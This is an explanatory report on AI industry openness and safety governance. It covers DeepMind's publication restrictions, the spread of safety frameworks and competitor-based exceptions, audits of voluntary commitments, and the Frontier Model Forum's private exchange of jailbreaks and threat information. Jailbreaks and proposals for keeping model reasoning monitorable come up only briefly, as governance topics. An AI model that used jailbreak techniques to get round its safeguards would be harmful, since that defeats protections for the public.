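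AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in May 2024, also predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, including possible drugs. DeepMind developed it with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that Google's parent, Alphabet, owns. Isomorphic had a commercial reason to keep the full system from competitors. This time *Nature* published a paper with pseudocode, a written outline of the algorithm, but no working code. Outside scientists had to use a website that limited how many predictions they could make and which molecules they could test.

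More than 1,000 people eventually signed an open letter to *Nature* protesting that, without the code, other researchers couldn't properly check the results or build on them. *Nature*'s editors replied that they wanted to publish more privately funded research, noting that companies fund a large share of research. Within days of the paper's publication, DeepMind promised to release the code for academic use within six months, and it did so in November 2024. Researchers could download the code for non-commercial work but had to apply for the weights.

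By that time Baidu and the start-up Chai Discovery had already built similar systems. The paper evidently gave well-funded groups enough detail to do this, so the delay probably did the most harm to academics who lacked the money or staff. The protest suggests that scientists and journals can push a company to be more open, at least if the company cares about its scientific reputation.

### DeepMind's stricter publication rules

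On 1 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. Seven current and former scientists described to the newspaper stricter vetting and more bureaucracy to protect the company's position in AI, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) also reports that researchers needed several approvals before publishing.

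The new rules included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Some coverage exaggerated the embargo. ZDNet Korea's *"제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란*, for example, described a minimum six-month delay without limiting it to these papers.

The scientists also told the Financial Times about specific papers that DeepMind had held back. One showed Gemini performing worse than OpenAI's GPT-4. Another exposed weaknesses in ChatGPT, and people at DeepMind reportedly worried that publishing it would look like retaliation. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* repeats a current researcher's remark from the Financial Times article: "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

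According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind acknowledged changing its policy but said it was still sharing a lot of research, pointing to the hundreds of papers it publishes. It also said it publishes work on security flaws after giving the affected company a chance to fix them. The blog post *Shifting Tides* reports another defence, that telling researchers early what they can publish saves them from wasting time on papers the company would later block. DeepMind's answer about security flaws doesn't settle what happened to the ChatGPT paper, because a company can routinely publish such work and still block one awkward result.

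The embargo may matter less than the power to refuse publication. If Google had held back the Transformer paper for six months, it would have appeared in December 2017, still almost five years before ChatGPT. An embargo is more useful for a method that competitors can put into a new model within a few months. By contrast, hiding an unfavourable comparison with GPT-4 protects Gemini's reputation and gives customers less information to judge the product by.

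Keeping capability knowledge secret could in principle make AI safer, but in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's racing model it helps mainly when the secretive company is in the lead. According to Fortune (2026), Google's models weren't competitive with the best American ones by August 2026. But every competitor can read a published paper, so the overall effect of Google's secrecy on safety is uncertain. Google itself has given mainly commercial reasons for restricting its research.

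Google doesn't appear to have relaxed the rules since. Hassabis told Semafor in January 2026 that commercial pressure kept companies from sharing some work as openly as before (*Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*). He called this a shame but understandable.

In August 2026 Hassabis handed day-to-day control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu, the executive in charge of Gemini. *Google's DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, in The Indian Express, cites Reuters sources who linked the reorganisation to Google's effort to build the leading model. Later that month Google announced that 90 DeepMind staff who assess its models' risks would move to the department that handles lobbying and public policy, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). Helen King, who leads the team, said the company would keep supporting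 external publication of research. Some of her staff worried that the move would limit their independence and their access to DeepMind's developers.

Another dispute that autumn concerned a clause some British staff found in their contracts, which barred them from criticising Google for life. Google dropped the post-employment restriction for new hires and told staff it wouldn't enforce the clause against people who left, but it didn't change existing contracts, according to International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. The clause is separate from the rules on papers, but it could discourage a former employee from explaining why DeepMind had blocked one.

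### Did the rules drive researchers away?

If Bostrom was right that capable researchers value the chance to publish, the new rules should have made DeepMind less attractive to them. ITdaily reports that some people left because of the rules, and that one researcher called a ban on publishing a "career killer".

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) was the first to report figures from the data company Zeki showing that DeepMind's position in recruitment has weakened. In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki counted in Europe, Africa and the Middle East, but by 2025–26 its share was only 18.6%. Worldwide, DeepMind hired about 12 people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. In 2025, the ratio of hires to departures was 3 to 1 at Meta, 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 22 to 1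 at Anthropic.

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said the decline coincided with the stricter publication rules, which is weak evidence that the rules caused it. Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory, Google Brain, in April 2023, so the 12-to-1 ratio could be too high if Zeki counted transferred staff as new hires. The analysis relies on public information about 20,900 people at ten companies and may miss some staff.

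Current and former employees gave Nolan other reasons for leaving, including large cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before they go public. Some also disliked the shift from open-ended research to commercial work on Gemini. Of the 29 AlphaFold 2 authors in Zeki's count, 13 have left. The Financial Times reported that DeepMind had moved most of the paper's authors to other projects in the preceding year, so a reassigned author could have left because of the new work, the publication rules or both.

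Where people went is also evidence against the publication rules being the main reason they left. Of those who left DeepMind in the 12 months before the analysis, 25% joined Anthropic and 14% joined OpenAI, and neither company publishes the full method behind its strongest models. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the Transformer paper, left for OpenAI in June 2026. The rules probably led some people to leave, particularly those who wanted academic careers, but pay and the kind of work on offer seem to explain more of the departures.

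### Whether companies as a whole publish less

Companies' share of papers at leading AI conferences has fallen, although the decline began before DeepMind's new rules. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined about 49,800 papers from ten conferences between 1998 and 2022. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. These figures are a lower bound, because a company's own researchers may not list their employer as a funder. The database also lacked NeurIPS, one of the most important AI conferences.

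*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) used a broader measure and more recent data. A language model classified 56,800 papers published at five conferences, including NeurIPS, between 2014 and 2024. A paper counted as industry-affiliated if at least one author worked for a company. The share of such papers rose over the decade as a whole but fell noticeably after a peak between 2018 and 2021.

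Coakley and colleagues sometimes describe the fall as a decline in the number of company papers, but their graph shows percentages. The total number of papers grew from 1,206 in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. A hypothetical drop from 30% of 6,000 papers to 20% of 12,000 would mean 600 more papers from companies.

The papers that companies do publish have become more complete. From 2018, papers with industry authors usually did better than purely academic ones on seven items that help others repeat the work, such as code, data and hardware details, but the difference over the whole period was small enough to be due to chance. Across all experimental papers, from both universities and companies, the share with open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%. Coakley and colleagues suggest that companies may now submit mainly work that no longer gives them a competitive advantage, which would explain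 why papers became more open while companies became more secretive.

Neither study can measure the effect of DeepMind's rules, since both combine all companies and end before the Financial Times report. Counting papers is also a poor way to find out whether companies are withholding their best ideas. If DeepMind withheld one paper as important as the Transformer paper and published 300 minor ones, the total would hardly change. DeepMind produced 12% of the most-cited AI papers of 2022, according to figures from the search start-up Zeta Alpha published in Sifted. Its share for 2026 would be more informative than a count of all its papers, although citations take time to build up.

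### Whether the 2016 statement still holds

The founders of the Partnership on AI never promised in 2016 to publish capability knowledge, so DeepMind's stricter rules don't break the specific promises made then. But the rules are much harder to reconcile with the statement that Google and DeepMind supported an open process for "developing AI". A company that withholds the size, training data and detailed methods of its main models isn't developing them openly in any ordinary sense, even if it also releases smaller models such as Gemma.

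Google has continued to describe AI as a shared project. In its review of 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) wrote that getting AI right "must be a collective effort" that included researchers, governments and the public. In September 2026 it launched the DeepMind Institute to publish essays on advanced AI, as Cadena 3's *Google DeepMind inaugura un instituto para ampliar el debate* reported. In one of the first essays, its safety researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argued that AI reasoning need not become harder for people to check. They suggested limiting how much step-by-step computation a model can do without leaving a readable record, or requiring developers to show that less transparent systems are just as easy to monitor. Competitors can use these proposals too, so publishing them shares safety knowledge.

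The 2016 statement therefore fits Google's later conduct better if "open" applies only to safety and science. Even then, DeepMind initially withheld the code for AlphaFold 3, a scientific model, and according to the Financial Times' sources it blocked a paper on ChatGPT's weaknesses, which was safety knowledge. Google seems willing to share in both areas unless publication could hurt its business or its relations with a competitor.

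## How safety practices spread from one company to another

Competitors can copy a safety practice from a published document without any agreement or exchange of secrets. The clearest example so far is the safety framework, a company's published policy on which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had their own within eight months. Companies also seem to have copied some of the exceptions in these policies.

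### Anthropic's policy of September 2023

Anthropic (2023) called its framework a Responsible Scaling Policy, where "scaling" means making models more capable through more computing power or better algorithms. Anthropic assigns each model an AI Safety Level (ASL), a system based loosely on the American biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs.

ASL-1 is for models that obviously can't cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic's examples of a catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Anthropic placed its model Claude 2 at ASL-2, which is for models that show early signs of dangerous abilities, such as giving information about biological weapons that is too unreliable to be useful. A model reaches ASL-3 if it substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it succeeds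 at half of a set of tasks that test whether it could copy itself and keep running without human help.

Each level has one set of safeguards for storing the model weights and another for letting people use the model. At ASL-3, Anthropic had to protect the weights well enough that criminals would be unlikely to steal them, and experts had to try to get dangerous help from the model before release. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever these safeguards were inadequate for its models' capabilities. It left ASL-4 undefined, but promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model.

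Anthropic measured a model's risk against what people could already do without it, so the model's level could drop if dangerous information became easier to find. In a footnote, it excluded other companies' language models from that comparison to avoid a "race to the bottom", so a danger already present in a rival's model would not become acceptable in Claude.

ARC Evals, a non-profit that tested models for dangerous abilities and is now called METR, had been developing the general idea and advised Anthropic on its policy. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, ARC Evals published an outline for other companies a few days after Anthropic's policy came out. Anthropic said in its announcement that it hoped the policy would provide "useful inspiration" to other companies, and it told the British government in *Responsible Capability Scaling* that it would like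 all frontier developers to adopt one. It had a commercial reason to want this as well as a safety reason, since a pause puts a company at less of a disadvantage if its rivals have promised to pause under the same conditions.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind changed

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December 2023. It acknowledged the organisations that had published Responsible Scaling Policies and encouraged the rest of the industry to do something similar. The Federation of American Scientists found that its structure was similar to ARC Evals' outline, but with new terms. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024.

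| | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | One safety level for the whole model | Low, medium, high or critical risk in each category | "Critical capability levels" in each risk area |
| Dangers covered | Catastrophic misuse; self-replication | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological weapons; persuasion; autonomy | Autonomy; biosecurity; cybersecurity; AI research |
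| When to stop | Pause training or delay release until the safeguards for that level are ready | No release above medium risk and no further development above high risk | Put work on hold if safeguards aren't ready, or take other measures |

OpenAI's main change was to rate each model twice, before and after safeguards. It could still sell a model with a high cybersecurity rating if safeguards brought the rating down to medium. This is sensible if the safeguards work, but it makes the decision depend heavily on OpenAI's own assessment of them. OpenAI also created an internal Safety Advisory Group and a process for finding kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet listed.

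Google DeepMind had been considering something similar for months. In September 2023 the British government had asked it to describe its approach to seven areas of safety, and the company's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) outlined a range of risk categories with recommended safeguards for each. Developers would put a model in a category before training, based on its expected performance, and check during training that it wasn't much more capable than they had predicted. A committee of experts could relax the safeguards afterwards. The May 2024 framework was more specific, because it named abilities that would make a model dangerous.

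All three companies therefore describe dangerous abilities before a model has them, test for those abilities, and decide in advance how to respond. OpenAI's acknowledgement shows that it drew on the earlier documents. It is harder to establish that Google did, because Google presented its plans as an extension of internal reviews that had been running for more than five years, and the British government was asking about the same subject at the time. Google might have arrived at a similar policy even if Anthropic had published nothing.

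### How the idea travelled

Published documents were probably the most important route, because companies cite them. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) notes that when OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025, it cited Meta's and Anthropic's frameworks to justify some of its principles. Meta's framework informed OpenAI's test for which risks to track. Under this test, a risk should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either sudden or irreversible. The wording of OpenAI's definition of severe harm also moved closer to Anthropic's, changing from harm to "many individuals" in 2023 to the death or grave injury of thousands of people in 2025.

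Anthropic and OpenAI also shared an adviser, ARC Evals, which tested both Claude and GPT-4 before release. Its staff therefore knew how both competitors worked and could recommend the same approach to each. The Frontier Model Forum later published technical reports on implementing safety frameworks.

Staff moves between companies may have helped safety practices spread, but there is little evidence for this. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, as had Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation behind ARC Evals. People who knew each other could discuss half-finished ideas more easily than strangers. But Anthropic and OpenAI credit ARC Evals and published policies, and neither attributes its framework to someone it hired from a competitor.

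Governments did most to spread the practice beyond the first few companies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which included a promise to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. At least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, more than half of them in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). The timing suggests that the deadline mattered, since Amazon, Microsoft and Meta could have copied Anthropic's policy as early as 2023.

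Not every company that made the promise kept it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) identified 12 companies with published frameworks, ten of which were among the 16 original signatories. Four other original signatories had not published one: Inflection AI, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the promise nor published a framework.

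Legislators then made parts of the practice compulsory. Company frameworks informed binding rules in the European Union, California and New York, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). California requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million each time they violate it. This gives companies a reason to keep their promises, but also to write vaguer ones that are harder to break.

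### How exceptions for competitors spread

Under its April 2025 framework, OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without similar protections. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said its safeguards would remain more protective than the competitor's.

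By May 2025, Anthropic had a similar exception, which was quite a change from the 2023 footnote. Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. But as Stelling and colleagues point out, it also wrote that it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor developed dangerous capabilities without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small.

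In version 3.0 of its framework, Google DeepMind added an exception that lets it consider how much risk a model adds to what competitors' models already create when deciding whether to release it. Google said it was balancing safety with innovation, but Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for its changes from version 2.0. The dates don't establish who copied whom, and the companies may have reached the same argument separately because they faced the same competition.

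**Marginal risk** is the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools and information already make possible. Suppose one company's safeguards block 95% of requests for help with a weapon, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards block only half. A determined criminal will use the rival's model, so the first company's stricter safeguards prevent little additional harm while still inconveniencing honest customers. The Frontier Model Forum has made the related point that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage.

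That reasoning is sound for a single decision by one company. But if the first company also drops to 50%, the criminal has two sources of help, and fixing the rival's model will no longer solve the problem. A third company can then cite both to justify lowering its own standard. Stelling and colleagues mention researchers who fear that standards could fall across the industry this way.

These clauses could also deter careless releases. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a safe pace because each expects the other to start racing if it cheats. In the same way, a company might hold back from a careless release if it had been warned that others would respond by loosening their safeguards. But this would only deter a company that fears that outcome, and a developer willing to release a dangerous model without safeguards may not fear it.

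Coggins and colleagues conclude that OpenAI's 2025 framework requires no safety practices, and that the chief executive can proceed without the Safety Advisory Group or reject its advice. They reach the first conclusion partly because they count a practice as required only if nobody can work around it, a test that hardly any voluntary company policy would pass. They also object that OpenAI encourages the release of models with "medium" dangerous capabilities, but it already allowed this in 2023. Their point about the chief executive is more serious, although OpenAI's board can reverse a decision.

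In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause on its own whenever its safeguards were inadequate, in version 3.0 of its policy. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would be less able to do useful safety research.

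It makes some sense for a company to pause only if it has a lead. In the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, too, the further ahead a leader is, the more precautions it can take without losing the race. But several companies are often close together at the frontier, so the condition may rarely be met. Anthropic did at least explain its change. Stelling and colleagues contrast its extensive public reasoning with the unexplained changes at Google DeepMind and xAI, where outsiders had to compare two versions to find out what the company had dropped.

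### Whether companies kept their 2023 promises

A company can also promise a government that it will share what it knows. In July 2023 seven companies, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The commitments covered testing, information sharing, protecting model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on risks to society, and using AI for problems such as disease and climate change. Google's *How we're partnering with the industry, governments and civil society* claims "significant progress" toward meeting the commitments.

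In August 2025, Wang, Huang and colleagues tested such claims in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all 16 companies, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of 2024. A company got one point for an indicator if the documents showed that it had met it, and zero if the researchers found no adequate evidence. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed 76% of the time, which is only moderately good, since two people guessing at random would agree about half the time. The whole team settled the disagreements.

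The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, or 23 of the 30 points. Apple came last with 13%. Four of the indicators were about sharing information:

| Indicator | Companies that met it | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Shares non-public information with other companies | 9 of 16 | Yes |
| Shares non-public information with governments | 2 of 16 | No |
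| Belongs to a forum for sharing information | 16 of 16 | Yes |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information about risks | 7 of 16 | Yes |

All 16 companies met the third indicator because they had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Companies earned points for the fourth largely by belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. Both indicators show that a company has joined a group, but they show very little about how often it shares useful information with the other members.

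Google arguably also deserved the point for sharing with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received it, because they had signed agreements giving the US institute access to their models. But the White House text refers to "governments" in general, and Google states on its partnerships page that the UK AI Safety Institute has access to some of its most capable models, though this is Google's own account and gives no detail.

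The scoring can also miss practices that companies keep quiet for good reasons. Google and 13 other companies scored zero on having a programme to detect insider threats. It would be surprising if a company of Google's size had none, and publishing the details could help a thief. The same problem applies to private warnings between competitors, which may be more useful because the public can't read them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may be meeting commitments without saying so, and recommend that future commitments require each company to report publicly on what it has done.

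Members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for other companies. Points awarded for Forum membership account for only a few percentage points of that gap. The Forum may have helped its members adopt better practices, but those members were also the largest developers, with the most staff to test models and write reports. All six members had signed the White House commitments in the first round.

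Wang and colleagues didn't compare what the companies did before and after signing, so a company that had tested its models for years would get the same points as one that started testing because of its promise. Some companies also got points without doing anything. The highest average score, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies got full marks because they didn't make models that produce either.

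### What the frameworks actually commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses how AI companies manage risk, scored the quality of the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria. Most of the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and they fall under four headings: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and deciding who is responsible. A firm commitment scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something.

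The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33% and the Abu Dhabi company G42 with 24%, while Google DeepMind received 20%. The scale is strict, since a company earns 25% for a criterion it addresses only partly and with few details. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write G42's framework.

Stelling and colleagues calculated what an imaginary framework would score if it matched the best company on every criterion. This score, which they call the peer ceiling, was 54%. A company could therefore score three times the median by copying passages that its competitors have already published. The gap between the ceiling and the median was widest for responsibility and oversight, at 75% and 20%.

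Companies evidently copied the general form of a framework much more readily than its stricter parts. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to develop or release a model. But only Anthropic described in detail a senior executive responsible for the policy, and seven companies did not mention internal audits. No other company adopted a process comparable to the one OpenAI introduced in 2023 for finding unlisted risks, and OpenAI itself had removed it by the time of the assessment.

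This is still imperfect evidence that companies are refusing to learn from each other, because a practice that suits one company may not suit another. Also, on 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score belonged to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues put at the frontier. A company can more easily make ambitious promises if its models are unlikely to reach the dangerous thresholds.

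Google DeepMind was the only company to cover all four dangers that Stelling and colleagues looked for: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. It also did well for linking the security of its model weights to specific threats. But it scored only 12% for oversight, partly because version 3.0 replaced the names of three internal councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function".

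Other wording became looser too. In version 2.0, Google said it would update a model's safety case, the structured argument that the model's risks are acceptable, through further testing and analysis of threats. In version 3.0, the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary". Google also removed a figure from version 2.0, which had given a doubling in the speed of AI research as an example of a dangerous acceleration. Google may have found the earlier wording impractical, but outsiders can't tell without an explanation.

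On sharing information with governments and other companies, Stelling and colleagues criticise low-scoring frameworks for phrases such as "may" and "aim to". Google scored 50%, higher than most of these, because it lists the kinds of information it would share. It is much vaguer about who would receive it, referring for example to "appropriate government authorities". It also only aims to inform them, and only if a model reaches a critical capability level and poses a material risk to public safety.

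The two studies scored OpenAI very differently on information sharing. Wang and colleagues gave it full marks based on published evidence of what companies do, while Stelling and colleagues gave it 10% based on what its framework promises. Both scores could be fair, because a company may share generously without promising to continue. Competitors would then have little ground to complain if it stopped.

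Written commitments can also make a company look better than it is. xAI promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them. An earlier draft of the framework set specific limits for dangerous cyber capabilities. Grok 4 exceeded those limits when it came out in July 2025, and xAI left them out of the final framework it published the following month.

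### Whether any of this reduces harm

Researchers can compare the contents of the frameworks companies have adopted, but neither study measures whether those frameworks have prevented any harm. The disasters they are meant to prevent are rare and extreme, so a few years without one prove very little. There is also no good comparison group, because companies without frameworks differ from those with them in size, country and the capability of their models.

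There is some evidence that safety policies have a more modest effect on what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its stricter ASL-3 protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the capability level that requires them. Anthropic's published policy apparently led it to accept extra cost and inconvenience before it had proof of danger. Anthropic might have done the same without a published policy, but the policy made the decision easier for outsiders to check.

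Researchers could get closer to measuring harm by testing the safeguards directly, recording how often skilled testers get dangerous help from a model and whether that rate falls after a company adopts a competitor's method. For now, the frameworks provide little to test against. None of the 12 sets a numerical standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also found that many frameworks don't explicitly link a model's capabilities to their likely real-world effects.

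## Confidential exchange of threats, weaknesses and incidents

Companies can copy each other's published policies, but some safety knowledge is too dangerous to publish. A prompt that reliably gets round a chatbot's safeguards is as useful to a criminal as to the engineer who has to block it. In March 2025 the largest American developers agreed to exchange this kind of information privately through the Frontier Model Forum.

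### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later, and these six were still its only members in June 2026. xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers do not belong to it.

The Frontier Model Forum's mission page lists three tasks: identifying best practices and supporting standards, advancing the science of AI safety and security, and helping companies, governments, academics and civil society share information. The Forum focuses on serious dangers to the public, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. It counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year, so a company can be some months behind the leaders and still qualify.

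The members fund the Forum through fees, and their representatives make up its operating board, so it has no equivalent of the Partnership on AI's non-profit directors. When the Forum started, its founders planned an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", but the Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the executive director and the operating board. Companies may speak more frankly in a body they control, but nobody on the board represents the people whom an unsafe model could harm.

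The Forum is a business association under US tax law and says it does not lobby. Meserole (2026), its executive director, told a US House subcommittee in *Testimony of Chris Meserole* that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to AI security research and evaluations.

### What the companies agreed to share

All members of the Frontier Model Forum signed the agreement, which covers three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The last column of the table below gives one way a competitor could use each kind.

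| Category | Examples | Possible use by a competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | "Jailbreaks", which are prompts that get round safeguards; tampering with training data | Test its own model for the same weakness |
| Threats | Likely attackers, their methods and the traces they leave | Search its own records for the same attacker |
| Capabilities of concern | A model's ability to help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or act without human control | Prepare tests and safeguards before its own model reaches that level |

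Only member companies can take part. The Forum had already tried something similar on a smaller scale, arranging for researchers at other member companies to hear about jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing and OpenAI's reports on misuse of its models.

The agreement also restricts how a company may use what it learns. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, all of which must serve safety or security. They include detecting attacks, testing models, improving safeguards and planning for incidents. A company may also use the information in training, for example by generating artificial examples that teach its model to refuse a dangerous request.

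This restriction is easier to apply to a jailbreak than to a capability of concern. Suppose one company warns the others that its unreleased model can carry out a long cyberattack unaided. The others are allowed to use the warning only to prepare safeguards, but their managers now also know how advanced their competitor is, and can hardly ignore that when they plan their next model. The models of Armstrong and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh differ on whether such knowledge makes competitors more or less careful.

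By February 2026 members had exchanged information in all three categories, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum mentions security weaknesses, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. It also used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use" prompts, questions about biology or computer security that could come from a researcher or an attacker. In May it added that the exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

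Outsiders can't check this. The Forum hasn't published the text of the agreement or said how many warnings members have exchanged, who sent them, how quickly they arrived or which models they improved. It calls the agreement voluntary, and its public descriptions include no duty to send anything, no deadline and no penalty for misusing a competitor's information.

Some of this secrecy is necessary, because a public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. But the Forum could safely publish how many warnings companies share each year and the typical delay between discovery and warning. Those two figures would show whether companies use the channel regularly or only when it suits them.

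### Sharing, reporting and responding

The May 2026 brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Suppose a company discovers that criminals have found a way to get weapons advice from its chatbot. Telling other developers how the method works is **information sharing**. Notifying a government body, usually because a law requires it, is **incident reporting**. Blocking the method, suspending the criminals' accounts and finding out what went wrong are part of **incident response**.

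Information sharing can be continuous and go in every direction, and it depends heavily on trust. Incident reporting normally starts when an event meets a legal definition, and the information goes only from the company to the authority. Incident response happens under time pressure, mostly inside the affected company, although outside lawyers and investigators may help. The brief points out that a regulator may receive a report without having the staff to act on it.

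The Forum wants narrow legal definitions of a reportable incident. It argues that a broad definition would give regulators too many minor reports to handle, and that a vague one would lead companies to report different things. The Forum would leave near misses and early warning signs mostly to voluntary sharing. It also warns that companies will tell each other less if taking part in a sharing group exposes them to reporting requirements.

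That last concern is reasonable, but a law can address it by requiring a report whenever an incident occurs, whether or not the company has told anyone. Companies would then gain no legal advantage by staying silent in the Forum. The Forum also objects to deadlines that leave no time for proper analysis. A law could meet that objection by requiring a short notice first and a full explanation later. The companies that fund the Forum would have to file these reports, so they have an interest in narrow definitions as well as a practical argument for them.

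In its slides for a government workshop that month, the Forum stated that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting". A warning that one member sends another through the Forum therefore shouldn't be mistaken for a report to a regulator.

### Why competitors contribute and why they hold back

Since the late 1990s, other industries, such as American banking and electric power, have set up information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs) to exchange warnings about cyberattacks. A member that spots an attack sends the details to the centre, which typically removes the member's name and alerts the rest. Each member gives up a little privacy in return for hearing about attacks before they reach its own systems.

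AI developers have similar reasons to contribute. The same attackers may try several chatbots, and a company that sends useful warnings can hope to receive some in return. A disaster at one developer could also bring distrust and stricter regulation on all of them.

But each company is still tempted to take more than it gives. Suppose a company loses 2 units in staff time and legal risk by sending a useful warning, which is worth 1 unit to each of the other five members. If all six companies each send one warning, each gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3. A company that sends nothing while the others contribute gains 5. If every company reasons this way, nobody sends anything and they all gain 0.

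In a group of six, members may notice if one never contributes, and they can respond by telling it less, but they can't easily tell whether it is holding back or has found nothing. The Forum also can't protect a sender's identity as easily as an ISAC with hundreds of members can. If a warning describes an unusually capable model, the other five companies can probably guess whose it is.

The information AI companies exchange is also more sensitive than what banks exchange. A bank that warns others about a fraudulent email reveals very little about its loans or investment strategy, while an AI company that reports a weakness is often describing the product it sells.

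According to the Forum's brief, companies are discouraged from sharing by fear of penalties from regulators, losing ground to competitors, and lawsuits. American law already reduces some of these fears for ordinary cyberattacks. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from lawsuits when they share signs of an attack under its rules, and it exempts what they give the government from public-records requests. Congress wrote the law with attacks on computer systems in mind, so it may not cover a prompt that makes a chatbot give advice on weapons. Congress also let the law lapse for several weeks in the autumn of 2025, which may have made companies less confident in its protections.

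Meserole asked for clear guidance on what companies may exchange under competition and export-control law, and on when information they volunteer to an agency could become public. Such guidance would remove a reason for staying silent, but it wouldn't give companies a reason to contribute. In the example above, legal protection might reduce what a company loses by sending a warning from 2 units to 1, but the company would still do better by relying on the others' warnings and sending none. The Forum could change that by giving the most detailed information only to companies that contribute regularly.

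Another possibility is a new centre that serves more organisations. President Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 called for an information-sharing centre for AI. Meserole argued in his testimony that governments should strengthen existing channels, because building on established relationships is faster than starting a new institution. This is probably true for the Forum's six members, but strengthening existing channels does less for smaller developers, or for hospitals and utilities that use the models. The Forum said in February 2026 that it would try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers.

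### Sharing information about copied models

Bloomberg reported on 6 April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun sharing information through the Forum about **adversarial distillation**, training a model on a rival's outputs to copy its abilities, against the rival's terms. The Hindustan Times carried the full article as *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The other details came from anonymous sources.

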